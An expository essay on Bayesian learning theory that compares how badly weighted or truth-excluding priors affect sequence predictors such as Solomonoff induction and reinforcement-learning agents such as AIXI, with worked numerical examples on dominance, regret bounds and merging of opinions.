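# Why misspecified priors damage reinforcement learners more than sequence predictors

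## What do a predictor and an agent each do with a prior?

A Bayesian learner lists possible explanations in advance, gives each a starting weight, and moves weight towards those that fit as data come in. The starting weights are the prior. Much of the theory of Bayesian learning concerns prediction, where the learner watches a process and forecasts what comes next. In reinforcement learning, the learner is an agent that tries actions in an unfamiliar environment and receives a numerical reward that measures how well it is doing. A predictor and an agent can use the same prior.

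Nobody has a recipe for choosing the right prior. On what Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, calls the establishment view among Bayesians, rationality requires coherent beliefs and a fixed rule for updating them but leaves the starting weights open. Those weights express assumptions, which suit some circumstances and fail in others. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that a prior over a continuous quantity consists of infinitely many probability statements, and no one has time to check them all against their beliefs. Priors therefore normally contain some error, and what matters is how much harm it does.

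### Hypotheses, weights and the mixture

A hypothesis, written ν, is a complete probabilistic account of where the data come from: for every finite string of observations x, it supplies the probability ν(x) that the data begin with x. The prior attaches a weight w(ν) to each hypothesis on a finite or countably infinite list, and the weights add up to one. The Bayesian mixture is the weighted average of all the hypotheses,

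ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x),

and the learner takes its forecasts from ξ. After observing x, it gives the next symbol a the probability ξ(xa)/ξ(x). Bayes' rule turns the prior weights into posterior weights,

w(ν | x) = w(ν) ν(x) / ξ(x),

so a hypothesis gains weight if it made the data more probable than the mixture did, and loses weight if it made them less probable.

Suppose a machine prints ones and zeros, and the learner considers two hypotheses. Under A, each symbol is a one with probability 0.9; under B, with probability 0.5. The prior weights are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so the mixture's probability for a one is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. If the machine prints a one, A's weight rises to 0.18/0.58, about 0.31, B's falls to about 0.69, and the probability of another one rises to 0.62. After two more ones, A's weight is 0.59, which is larger than B's. If the first symbol had been a zero, A's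 weight would have dropped to 0.02/0.42, a little under 0.05. The learner never chooses between A and B, but keeps averaging their predictions and updates the weights after each symbol.

### Predicting

In the passive setting, the learner only forecasts. After seeing the first t symbols, it assigns probabilities to the next one, and its forecast doesn't affect which symbol arrives. Leike (2016) writes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on Bayesian agents, that this kind of learning "only observes the data and does not interfere with its generation". For example, a bad weather forecast doesn't change tomorrow's weather or prevent the forecaster from seeing all of it.

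Theorists often score forecasts by logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that came up. With logarithms to base 2, the mixture's probability of 0.58 for the first one gives a loss of 0.79 bits, whereas a predictor that used hypothesis A alone would have had a loss of 0.15 bits. The difference, 0.63 bits, is the mixture's regret after one symbol. Regret in general is a shortfall against a stated comparator. For predictors, Sterkenburg defines it as the extra loss that one predictor has accumulated relative to another on the same sequence. Whether a Bayesian predictor's regret stays bounded depends on a property called dominance, which also underlies the convergence of forecasts known as merging of opinions.

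### Acting

In the active setting, the agent chooses an action at each time step and then receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. The history is the record of past actions and percepts. A policy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history, possibly at random. Hypotheses now describe environments. Given a history and an action, an environment ν assigns a probability to each possible next percept. This setting is more general than most of reinforcement learning, where the next percept usually depends only on the current state and action. Here it may depend on the whole history, and the environment may contain traps, which are situations that permanently lower the reward an agent can reach.

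An agent with an endless future needs some way to add up its rewards, since the plain sum can be infinite. Discounting solves this by giving later rewards less weight. In the commonest scheme a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as one now, for a fixed γ below one. With γ = 0.9, the first 22 steps carry about 90 per cent of the total weight. The value of a policy π in an environment ν is its expected discounted reward there,

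V(π, ν) = (1 − γ) × E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and E the average over the histories that π and ν produce together. The factor 1 − γ, which Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also use, keeps the value between 0 and 1 when every reward lies in that range. If the actions and percepts are finite in number as well, some policy attains the highest possible value in each environment. That policy is optimal for that environment.

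An agent that does not know its environment can form the mixture ξ of all the environments on its list and follow the policy with the highest value in ξ. Such an agent is called Bayes-optimal. To choose an action, it must in principle work through a tree of possible futures. For each action, it considers every percept that could follow, weighted by the mixture's probability. After each percept, it considers the best next action under the updated weights, and so on. The calculation therefore includes what the agent would learn and how it would use that knowledge.

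*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, an online tutorial, describes a bird that steps on levers in the hope of getting seeds. Suppose the bird has two levers. It knows that the first always gives a reward of 0.6. It has two hypotheses about the second. Under the generous hypothesis, the lever gives a reward of 1 every time, and under the empty hypothesis, it never gives a reward. The bird's prior assigns 0.2 to the generous hypothesis and 0.8 to the empty one, and γ is 0.9.

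Staying with the first lever for good has a value of 0.6. The bird could instead try the second lever once, keep to it if it gives a reward, and otherwise go back. Under the generous hypothesis, this plan has a value of 1. Under the empty one, the bird loses the first reward and collects 0.6 from then on, for a value of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The mixture value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.54 = 0.632, so the Bayes-optimal bird tries the second lever. If the weight of the generous hypothesis were 0.1, the value of the trial would fall to 0.586, less than 0.6, and the Bayes-optimal bird would stay with the first lever.

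For an agent, regret usually means the gap between the value of the optimal policy in the true environment and the value of the policy the agent follows. If the second lever is generous, a bird that never tries it has a regret of 0.4. If the lever is empty, a bird that tries it once has a regret of 0.06. The Bayesian regret is the average of a policy's regrets across environments, weighted by the prior. Here it is 0.08 for never trying the second lever and 0.048 for trying it once. The Bayes-optimal policy minimizes this average, but it can still have a large regret in the true environment.

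Regret involves a different comparison in each setting. A predictor and its comparator see the same sequence of symbols, but an agent's comparator would have acted differently and so would have had a different history, including percepts the agent never received.

### A prior over everything computable

The standard idealised predictor and agent both use a prior over every hypothesis that a computer program can express. The predictor is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. In the usual form of its prior, a hypothesis ν has a weight proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple hypotheses start with much more weight than complex ones, but every hypothesis in the class starts with some. The agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.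 It is the Bayes-optimal agent for a prior of the same kind over environments. Strictly, both classes also include hypotheses whose probabilities a program can approach from below without ever establishing how close it has come. Neither Solomonoff induction nor AIXI is computable, so they serve as theoretical limiting cases rather than designs.

Even these priors involve a choice of universal Turing machine, the abstract computer that defines the language the programs are written in. A program's length depends on the machine, so different machines give different weights to the same hypotheses. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, saw no prospect of settling which machine to use.

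### Two ways for a prior to be wrong

A prior can give the true hypothesis too little weight, or it can give it none. Data can correct the first error. In the earlier example of the machine that prints 1s and 0s, suppose A is true but has a prior weight of only one in a million. Each 1 multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each 0 multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so 24 1s in a row would make A more probable than B. If A's prior weight is zero, however, the numerator in Bayes' rule is zero, and A's posterior weight stays zero whatever the data. This is true whether the learner ruled A out or never considered it.

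If a prior gives positive weight to the true hypothesis, theorists call the setting realizable and say that the prior has a grain of truth. Otherwise the setting is non-realizable. A learner can easily exclude the truth without noticing. For example, a learner who allows for every possible bias of a coin but assumes the tosses are independent has excluded a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails.

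Adding more hypotheses does not remove the difficulty, at least for a learner that can actually be run. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by choosing, at every step, a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, and the predictor never learns to forecast it. A computable Bayesian mixture must therefore give zero weight to some computable source. Solomonoff induction avoids this only by being incomputable. AIXI's prior excludes any environment that contains a second AIXI, as Meulemans and colleagues note, so when two such agents meet, neither has a grain of truth about the other.

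The literature uses the word "misspecified" for both errors, sometimes without distinguishing them. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an online essay, a prior is misspecified only if it gives the true environment probability zero. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study a learner that meets many tasks in turn, such as a news site that must guess the tastes of each new visitor. The tasks follow a distribution, and a prior is misspecified if it differs from that distribution, even if it still gives the truth some small probability. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) applies this usage to a true parameter that is one fixed number, so every prior that spreads its weight over more than one value is misspecified.

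Jewson distinguishes prior misspecification, a fault in the weights, from model misspecification, where no hypothesis in the model matches the source. Jewson considers model misspecification more troublesome in models with finitely many parameters, because the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but more data generally do not correct a wrong model. This comparison comes from statistical inference on data already collected, where no one's actions affect which data come next.

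Here, a "misspecified prior" is one that either is badly weighted or excludes the truth. A badly weighted prior gives the true source a positive but very small weight, so the setting is still realizable. Excluding the true source makes the setting non-realizable.

The claim to be tested is that when a predictor and an agent start from the same misspecified prior, the error adds a bounded amount to the predictor's total loss, while the agent may never collect the evidence that would correct it and can do badly forever. Whether this holds may depend on whether the prior is badly weighted or excludes the truth.

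## Why does a prior with bad weights cost a predictor so little?

Suppose the true source, μ, is on the predictor's list with a positive weight w. The mixture's probability for a string x is a sum of terms that are never negative, and wμ(x) is one of them. The sum is therefore at least as large as that term:

ξ(x) ≥ w μ(x) for every finite string x.

This inequality is dominance, which Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls the most important property of the mixture. The mixture gives every string at least w times the probability that μ gives it, however much weight the other hypotheses have.

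### The total price

The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each taken given the symbols before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so a predictor's total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole string. For the mixture the total is −ln ξ(x), and for a predictor that knew μ it is −ln μ(x). On any string that μ can produce, the mixture's excess loss is

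ln(1/ξ(x)) − ln(1/μ(x)) = ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(μ(x)/(w μ(x))) = ln(1/w).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The right-hand side depends on neither the string nor its length, so the expected excess can't exceed ln(1/w) either, even over an endless sequence. With w = 1/20, the limit is 3.0 nats in total. With w = 2^(−20), about one in a million, it is 13.9 nats. The second weight is more than 50,000 times smaller than the first, but its limit is less than five times as high.

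Bayes' rule limits a passive predictor's total loss because the symbols it forecasts badly are evidence against the hypotheses behind those forecasts. The posterior weight of μ is wμ(x)/ξ(x), so each nat that the mixture loses relative to μ multiplies the weight of μ by e, about 2.72. The weight starts at w and can't exceed one, so the mixture can't lose more than ln(1/w) nats relative to μ. Take the earlier case in which machine A (ones with probability 0.9) is the true source but has a weight of one in a million, with the rest on B (probability 0.5). At first the mixture forecasts almost exactly as B would, and loses an average of 0.37 nats per symbol relative to A. The log odds of A against B rise at the same rate, so A and B have equal weight after about 38 symbols.

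One more step turns log loss into errors in the forecasts themselves. For binary data, let p be the probability that μ gives to a one at some step and q the mixture's probability for it. The expected excess loss at that step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

and by Pinsker's inequality this is at least 2(p − q)². Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures*, use the same two steps, the chain rule and then Pinsker. Summing over all steps gives

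Σ E[(p − q)²] ≤ ½ ln(1/w).

The limit on the expected total squared error is 1.5 for a prior weight of w = 1/20 and 6.9 for w = 2^(−20). Each forecast that misses by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to that total, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most 150 in the first case and 693 in the second, however long the sequence runs.

These results hold only on average, so an unlucky run could in principle produce far more error. Hutter bounds the tail of a related measure of error, the squared Hellinger distance. The probability that its total exceeds ln(1/w) by more than c is at most e^(−c/2), which is under one per cent for c = 10.

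### Counting wrong guesses

If the source is deterministic, μ gives probability one to a single infinite sequence. Suppose the predictor always guesses the symbol that is more probable under the mixture. When it guesses wrong, the actual symbol had a probability of at most one half, so the mixture's probability for the sequence so far at least halves. That probability starts at one and never falls below w, so the predictor makes at most log₂(1/w) wrong guesses, as Leike shows. This limit is 4 for w = 1/20 and 20 for w = 2^(−20).

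Even a predictor that knows μ keeps making mistakes on a random source, so the harm from a bad prior is the number of extra mistakes it causes. This number stays bounded if the true probabilities stay away from one half. When the mixture's guess differs from the guess based on μ, p and q lie on opposite sides of one half. If p is a distance δ from one half, the wrong guess adds 2δ expected mistakes, while the divergence at that step is at least 2δ². Leike concludes that the expected number of extra mistakes is at most ln(1/w)/ε if δ never drops below ε. For machine A, ε is 0.4, so a prior weight of 2^(−20) leads to at most 35 extra mistakes on average.

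Without such a gap the price can keep growing, though slowly. Hutter considers any loss between 0 and 1 per step that depends on the prediction and on the symbol that follows. If L is the expected total loss of the best predictor that knows μ, and L′ that of the mixture's, then

√L′ ≤ √L + √(2 ln(1/w)).

For w = 2^(−20), the mixture's loss is at most about 233 when the informed loss is 100, and at most about 11,080 when the informed loss is 10,000. The second excess is only 11 per cent, and the percentage keeps shrinking as the informed loss grows. For log loss, it is exactly right that a badly weighted prior adds only a bounded amount. For other losses, the theorem guarantees in general only that the extra loss becomes negligible relative to the unavoidable loss.

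Priors over a continuous quantity are a borderline case because no single value has positive weight. Laplace's rule, which comes from a uniform prior over the bias of a coin, gives a one the probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k ones in n tosses. Ryabko and Hutter show that its probability for any string of n tosses is at least 1/(n + 1) times that of the true coin. Unlike a fixed prior weight, this lower bound falls as n grows, and the excess log loss can reach ln(n + 1). That is 6.9 nats after a thousand tosses and 13.8 after a million, which is about the limit on total excess log loss when the truth has a prior weight of 2^(−20). Hutter's general rule for smooth models with d parameters is that the excess grows like (d/2) ln n.

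### Changing the universal machine

Under Solomonoff induction, w is about 2^(−K(μ)), so ln(1/w) is about K(μ) ln 2. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states Solomonoff's 1978 theorem that, for any computable source, the expected sum of squared errors is at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. The halving argument shows that the predictor makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses on a deterministic sequence that a 1,000-bit program can print. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes Solomonoff's theorem as the main justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity. Both conditions matter, because any predictor meets a bound of K(μ) mistakes on a sequence shorter than K(μ).

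The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of universal machine can matter. Given two universal machines U and V, some program makes U imitate V. If that program is c bits long, then anything V can do with a program of k bits, U can do with about k + c. Moving from V to U therefore reduces the weight of any hypothesis by a factor of at most about 2^c, and raises the bound on the predictor's total extra log loss by at most about c ln 2 nats. The constant c does not depend on the hypothesis or the amount of data. So even with a badly chosen machine, a Solomonoff predictor's total extra loss is finite for every computable source, a guarantee that AIXI lacks.

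Sterkenburg objects that "up to a constant" obscures how much the choice of machine can matter. For any two fixed machines, the difference between a sequence's two complexities, divided by its length, goes to zero as the sequence grows. But for any fixed sequence, there are pairs of machines that make the difference in complexity arbitrarily large. For instance, a machine could have a very short instruction for "print a thousand ones, then zeros forever" and need a long program for "print ones forever". After a thousand ones, a Solomonoff predictor built on this machine would assign a high probability to a zero. The theorem ensures that the predictor would recover if the ones continued, but gives no reason to prefer a different machine beforehand.

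### Merging of opinions

The bounds so far concern the next symbol. A learner may also forecast the distant future, for example whether a zero will ever appear again. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that these forecasts converge too, under a condition weaker than dominance.

The condition, absolute continuity, requires every event with probability zero under the learner's distribution ξ to have probability zero under μ as well. This includes events that depend on the whole infinite sequence, so the condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose A is true, but the learner is certain of machine B, the fair one. The learner gives every finite string of length n the positive probability 2^(−n), so no finite set of data can contradict it outright. But the event that the proportion of ones tends to 0.9 has probability zero under B and one under A, so absolute continuity fails. If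 the learner moves one millionth of the weight to A, the event has probability one in a million under the mixture, and the condition holds. Dominance implies absolute continuity because ξ(E) ≥ wμ(E) for every event E.

Absolute continuity does not imply dominance. In an example from Leike, a source prints ones with probability 2/3 until the first zero, then behaves like a fair coin. A learner that assumes a fair coin throughout assigns a run of t ones (3/4)^t times its true probability. This factor approaches zero as t grows, so dominance fails. Absolute continuity still holds because a zero eventually appears with probability 1, and the learner's probabilities are correct from then on.

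The Blackwell–Dubins theorem states that if μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ, then with μ-probability one

sup over E of |ξ(E | x₁…xₙ) − μ(E | x₁…xₙ)| → 0 as n grows,

where E ranges over all events, however remote. The largest disagreement about anything in the future goes to zero.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture with a full proof, works with the ratio Zₙ = μ(x₁…xₙ)/ξ(x₁…xₙ). Suppose for a moment that the data come from ξ. The average of the next value of the ratio, weighted by ξ's probabilities for the next symbol, is then its present value, which makes Zₙ a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game. A martingale that never goes below zero must settle down to a limit Z. Absolute continuity carries this convergence over to data from μ, and it also ensures that Z is positive with μ-probability one. The largest disagreement after n symbols turns out to equal

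E[ |Z − Zₙ| given x₁…xₙ ] / (2Zₙ),

with the average taken under ξ. The numerator goes to zero because the ratio settles, and the denominator approaches a positive number, so the disagreement vanishes. Put informally, if ξ and μ still disagreed about some future event, seeing whether it happened would move the ratio, and a ratio that has settled leaves no room for such moves. Under dominance Zₙ can never exceed 1/w, which makes the step for the numerator easier.

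The posterior weight of μ is w times Zₙ, so it also converges to a positive value. That value can be less than 1, because another hypothesis on the list may make the same predictions as μ from some point on. Data after that point can't distinguish the two, but a predictor doesn't need to know which is true.

### How much of the condition is necessary?

Kalai and Lehrer (1992) extended the theorem to study whether players in a long game learn to predict one another. Their results include a partial converse, which Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, state for a learner who gives every finite string a positive probability. If such a learner's forecasts merge with μ, then μ must be absolutely continuous with respect to the learner's distribution. The converse can fail without the positive-probability condition. Leike describes a method that always forecasts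 from the single hypothesis with the shortest combined description of itself and the data. This method can give probability zero to a string the true source might produce, yet its forecasts merge with any source on its list.

Full merging is a strict standard that many good predictors don't meet. QuantEcon simulates two observers of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.65. One starts out expecting heads with probability 1/9, the other with probability 8/9. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only 0.011. Their largest disagreement about the infinite future is still 0.23, down from 0.99, because they differ over the exact long-run proportion of heads. Neither can ever merge fully with the coin's true distribution, because both spread their prior smoothly over all possible biases and so give probability zero to a long-run proportion of exactly 0.65, which is certain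 to occur.

Weak merging, which Kalai and Lehrer also studied, requires only that forecasts of the next symbol, or of any fixed number of future symbols, approach the true probabilities. Laplace's rule merges weakly with coins of every bias, but no single distribution can merge fully with all of them. Leike shows that weak merging occurs if the ratio ξ(x₁…xₙ)/μ(x₁…xₙ) changes at each step by a factor that tends to one, even if the ratio itself goes to zero.

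Ryabko and Hutter found that weak merging can fail even when the ratio of the predictor's probability to the true probability falls very slowly. Suppose the true sequence is all ones, and a predictor forecasts it perfectly except at infinitely many, increasingly rare steps, where it gives a one a probability of one half. The ratio halves at each of these steps, so it can fall as slowly as we like if they are rare enough. The average error then goes to zero, but the forecasts are still badly wrong infinitely often. A positive prior weight w on the truth rules this out, because the ratio can then halve at most log₂(1/w) times.

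### When do the errors come?

The ln(1/w) bound limits a predictor's total excess loss but not when that loss occurs. Suppose a predictor has two hypotheses, "ones forever" and "a million ones, then zeros forever", and that the second is true with a weight of 2^(−20). For a million steps the forecasts are nearly perfect. At the next step the mixture gives a zero a probability of 2^(−20), and the predictor incurs the whole loss of 13.9 nats at once. From then on it makes no errors. Its earlier success was no evidence against the switch to zeros, because both hypotheses predicted the same million ones.

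*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* analyses the loss still to come after a given string of data x. The derivation above also applies from that point, with the posterior weight of μ in place of w, so the expected future excess is at most ln(1/w(μ | x)). In the example, this bound stays at 13.9 nats for the full million steps. A predictor can't calculate this bound without knowing which hypothesis is true.

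Solomonoff induction always includes hypotheses of the form "the pattern breaks at step t", which have short programs whenever t has a short description. Leike notes that the predictor still makes few mistakes in total on a computable sequence, but these hypotheses make its probability for the correct symbol approach 1 more slowly than any computable rate.

The bound on total errors may also be too large to be useful. Suppose two universal machines differ so much that one needs a program of a megabyte, or 8 million bits, to imitate the other. The invariance theorem then allows 8 million additional wrong guesses on a deterministic sequence. At one forecast a day, making that many errors would take about 22,000 years. This is a worst-case bound, so a predictor may do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

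Full merging has no comparable bound on total error. Vovk (2024), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, notes that all the results he knows of about forecasts for the infinite future are asymptotic, while results about the next symbol can also cover finite stretches of data.

### Certain according to whom?

Both convergence theorems hold with μ-probability one, so they don't rule out failure on sets of sequences that have probability zero under μ. For example, if machine B is the true source, an endless run of ones has probability zero, but on that run a predictor with A and B on its list would converge on A. Sterkenburg points out that for any two Solomonoff predictors there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge to each other.

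A Bayesian predictor can be certain, before seeing any data, that its forecasts will converge to those of the true source. Under each hypothesis on its list, the mixture's forecasts converge with probability one to that hypothesis's forecasts, so the mixture also assigns probability one to convergence. This certainty depends on the list and would be just as strong if the true source were not on it.

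Vovk proves a version of the theorem that does not assume a true source. Two forecasters announce probabilities for the whole future at every step, and a sceptic bets against each of them at the odds they announce, starting with one unit of play money against each and never going into debt. Vovk constructs a betting strategy that guarantees one of two outcomes for every possible sequence. Either the two sets of forecasts converge, or the sceptic's winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit, which discredits that forecaster. The strategy waits until the forecasts differ clearly, then places bets that increase the product of the sceptic's two fortunes whatever happens next. Because the guarantee covers every sequence, it answers the worry about exceptional ones, but it guarantees agreement only between forecasters whom the bets have not discredited.

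The Blackwell–Dubins theorem also requires countable additivity, which means that the probability that some event in an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference, a standard foundation for Bayesianism, require this only for finite lists. Pomatto and colleagues show that two people can satisfy Savage's axioms, start with compatible opinions, see the same data and still disagree forever. The mixtures considered here are countably additive, so they avoid this problem.

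### Can convergence excuse an arbitrary prior?

Defenders of Solomonoff induction use these theorems to answer the complaint that its prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine. They reply that any two such priors dominate each other, so the effect of the choice disappears as data come in. They answer a second complaint, that nobody can compute the predictions, by saying that computable methods can approximate them.

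Neth argued in 2023 that the two replies undermine each other, a dilemma that Sterkenburg also reports. Anyone who forecasts must use a computable approximation. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may exclude different sequences, each giving zero probability to one that has positive probability under the other. In that case neither is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, and nothing guarantees that their forecasts will converge. The influence of the machine, or of the approximation method, may never disappear.

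One response is that the incomputable prior expresses what the forecaster believes and the approximation is only a calculating aid. But it is doubtful that anything with finite computing power can hold beliefs it cannot compute. Another response is to allow only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. These would converge, but they would all exclude the same computable sequences, so the method would no longer be universal.

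Solomonoff called the ideal a "gold standard" for practical methods to approach. Sterkenburg doubts that it can guide them, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal machine and limit on computing time. The theory also provides no way to tell which approximations do well early on. Sterkenburg also denies that the theorems vindicate a preference for simple hypotheses, since the proof of reliability relies on dominance, which any positive weights provide.

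These objections leave the ln(1/w) bound intact. They concern its premise that the mixture includes the source, because any computable predictor must risk leaving some sources out. For the sources it does cover, a practical method can keep much of the guarantee. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that the step from log loss to squared error works for any predictor, mixture or not. An approximation ρ therefore predicts well wherever the ratio μ(x)/ρ(x) grows slowly. One example is the speed prior, a computable relative of Solomonoff's prior that also penalises programs for taking a long time to run. Leike reports that for any source whose probabilities an algorithm can estimate in polynomial time, the ratio grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the data and the source's own log loss. The speed prior's average error in forecasting the next symbol then tends to zero.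 The time limit is an assumption about the source, and Sterkenburg advises examining such assumptions directly instead of looking for a prior that makes none.

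## How badly can a predictor do when no hypothesis is true?

If the true source has no weight in the prior, the forecasts may have nothing true to converge to, but dominance still holds. The inequality ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) ν(x) is true of every hypothesis ν on the list and every string x, whatever produced x. Taking logarithms gives

ln(1/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/ν(x)) + ln(1/w(ν)).

The left-hand side is the mixture's total log loss on x, and the first term on the right is the total log loss of ν. So on every sequence, not just on average over a source, the mixture loses at most ln(1/w(ν)) more than ν does, even when ν is the best hypothesis for that sequence. Massari (2020), in *On the survival of agents that under-react to information*, also shows that a mixture over a finite list never has a smaller total loss than the best hypothesis in hindsight, because a weighted average of probabilities can't exceed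 the largest of them.

When no hypothesis is true, the predictor is compared with the best hypothesis instead of the truth, and the best hypothesis can predict much worse than the truth. Suppose the machine from the earlier examples prints ones with probability 0.7, while the learner considers only A (0.9) and B (0.5) and gives them equal weight. The average loss per symbol is 0.765 nats for A, 0.693 for B, and 0.611 for a predictor that knows the true probability. The weight moves to B, and the mixture's total loss is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, more than B's. But the mixture keeps losing about 0.082 nats per symbol more than the predictor that knows the true probability, which adds up to about 82 nats after a thousand symbols and 820 after ten thousand.

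The bound is useless if every hypothesis gives probability zero to something that happens, because the best loss is then infinite. It also applies only to hypotheses with positive weight, which matters when the class is too large to list. Ryabko (2019), in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, constructs a class for which every Bayesian mixture can fall behind some member by an amount proportional to the length n of the data, although another predictor keeps its average shortfall per step near zero in the long run. This can't happen when the source belongs to the class, because for any predictor, some mixture over the class comes within about 8 log₂ n bits of it on every source in the class. Ryabko concludes that it is better to enlarge a class until it includes the source, even if the larger class contains sources that nobody can learn to predict well. Putnam's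 argument limits how far this is possible for a computable predictor.

### Laplace's rule on patterned sequences

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows how much a predictor's performance depends on the quality of its best hypothesis. In its examples, the learner forecasts by Laplace's rule, which assumes independent tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias.

Suppose the tosses alternate, starting with tails. The forecast probability of heads is exactly 1/2 after an even number of tosses and slightly lower after an odd number, and it converges to 1/2. No fixed bias predicts this sequence better than 1/2, so the essay counts the result as a reasonable approximation. But the learner never learns the pattern, so it loses about 0.69 nats on every toss, while someone who knew the pattern would lose nothing.

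In the essay's other sequence, one head is followed by two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, each run twice as long as the last. The forecast for heads is exactly 2/3 at the end of every run of heads. At the end of successive runs of tails it is 2/5, then 6/17, then values ever closer to 1/3. The forecast keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3 and never becomes a good approximation to anything. The learner therefore favours the wrong side for about the first third of each run, which is 171 tosses in the run of 512 tails.

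Even here the learner stays within the earlier limit of ln(n + 1) nats of the best coin. Under the rule's uniform prior, any particular string with k heads in n tosses has probability

1 / ((n + 1) C(n, k)),

where C(n, k) is the number of such strings. The best coin in hindsight has bias k/n. Its probability for the string, divided by the learner's, is n + 1 times the probability that this coin produces exactly k heads in n tosses. That probability is at most one, so the limit holds on every sequence. After the run of 512 tails there have been 341 heads in 1,023 tosses. The best coin has bias 1/3 and has lost 651 nats, and Laplace's rule has lost 654. The limit would have allowed a difference of 6.9.

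### A sequence that defeats the predictor

Putnam's construction works against any predictor of two symbols, computable or not. At each step it picks a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half, so the predictor loses at least ln 2 nats per step, or at least 693 nats in a thousand steps. A predictor that always forecasts one half would lose about 693 nats on any sequence of that length.

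If the predictor is a mixture, the bound still holds on this sequence, so every hypothesis ν on the list must also have lost at least n ln 2 − ln(1/w(ν)) nats after n steps. The mixture still predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis, but all the hypotheses predict this sequence badly.

To see how such a sequence arises, suppose a learner forecasts with Laplace's rule and always guesses the more probable side, or heads if the two are equally probable. The first forecast is 1/2, so the learner guesses heads. Let the toss be tails. The forecast for heads falls to 1/3, so the learner guesses tails. Let the second toss be heads, which returns the forecast to 1/2. Continuing this way produces an alternating sequence on which the learner is wrong every time. Over a thousand tosses it makes 1,000 errors, while always guessing heads would make 500. Yet its log loss exceeds that of the best coin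 by only 3.2 nats.

A predictor can therefore have a small excess in log loss but a large excess in wrong guesses. The earlier limits on forecasting errors relied on comparing the mixture with the truth, which no forecast can beat in expected log loss. But the mixture can beat a false hypothesis at some steps and do much worse at others, with the gains and losses canceling in the total.

### Where the posterior goes

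Much of the theory of wrong models concerns sources that are random but steady. Berk proved in 1966, under strict conditions, that when the data are independent draws from one source, the posterior weight concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from that source. This is why the weight moves to B when the machine prints ones with probability 0.7. Jewson reports that Kleijn and van der Vaart later showed that, for smooth models with finitely many parameters, the posterior is shaped like a bell curve around the closest parameter value. But the width of the curve is generally wrong, so an interval that holds 95 per cent of the posterior weight need not contain the closest value in 95 per cent of repeated samples.

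The posterior can also concentrate misleadingly when two hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a fair coin and a learner who allows only biases of 0.2 and 0.8, which are equally wrong. After 10,000 tosses, the probability is at least 0.32 that one of them has a posterior weight below about 2^(−50). The learner is then almost certain that the bias is 0.2 because of a small surplus of tails, or 0.8 because of a small surplus of heads, and may later become just as certain of the other value.

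*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) extends Berk's result to many sources in which each symbol depends on earlier ones. The main assumption comes from ergodic theory, the study of processes in which one long run is representative of the whole. For each hypothesis, the average log loss per step, relative to the true source, must converge to a limit. Under further conditions on the prior, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest limit. If that limit is h, the squared Hellinger distance between the forecast for the next symbol and the true probabilities is eventually at most about h.

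The doubling runs violate this assumption. The proportion of heads keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3, and so does the average loss of any biased coin, so the coin that looks best at the end of one run looks bad at the end of the next. Shalizi writes that it is hard to see how Bayesian updating could succeed when a hypothesis's past performance is no guide to its future. The further conditions are also demanding because they depend on both the prior and the source, so a learner can't check them by looking at the prior alone.

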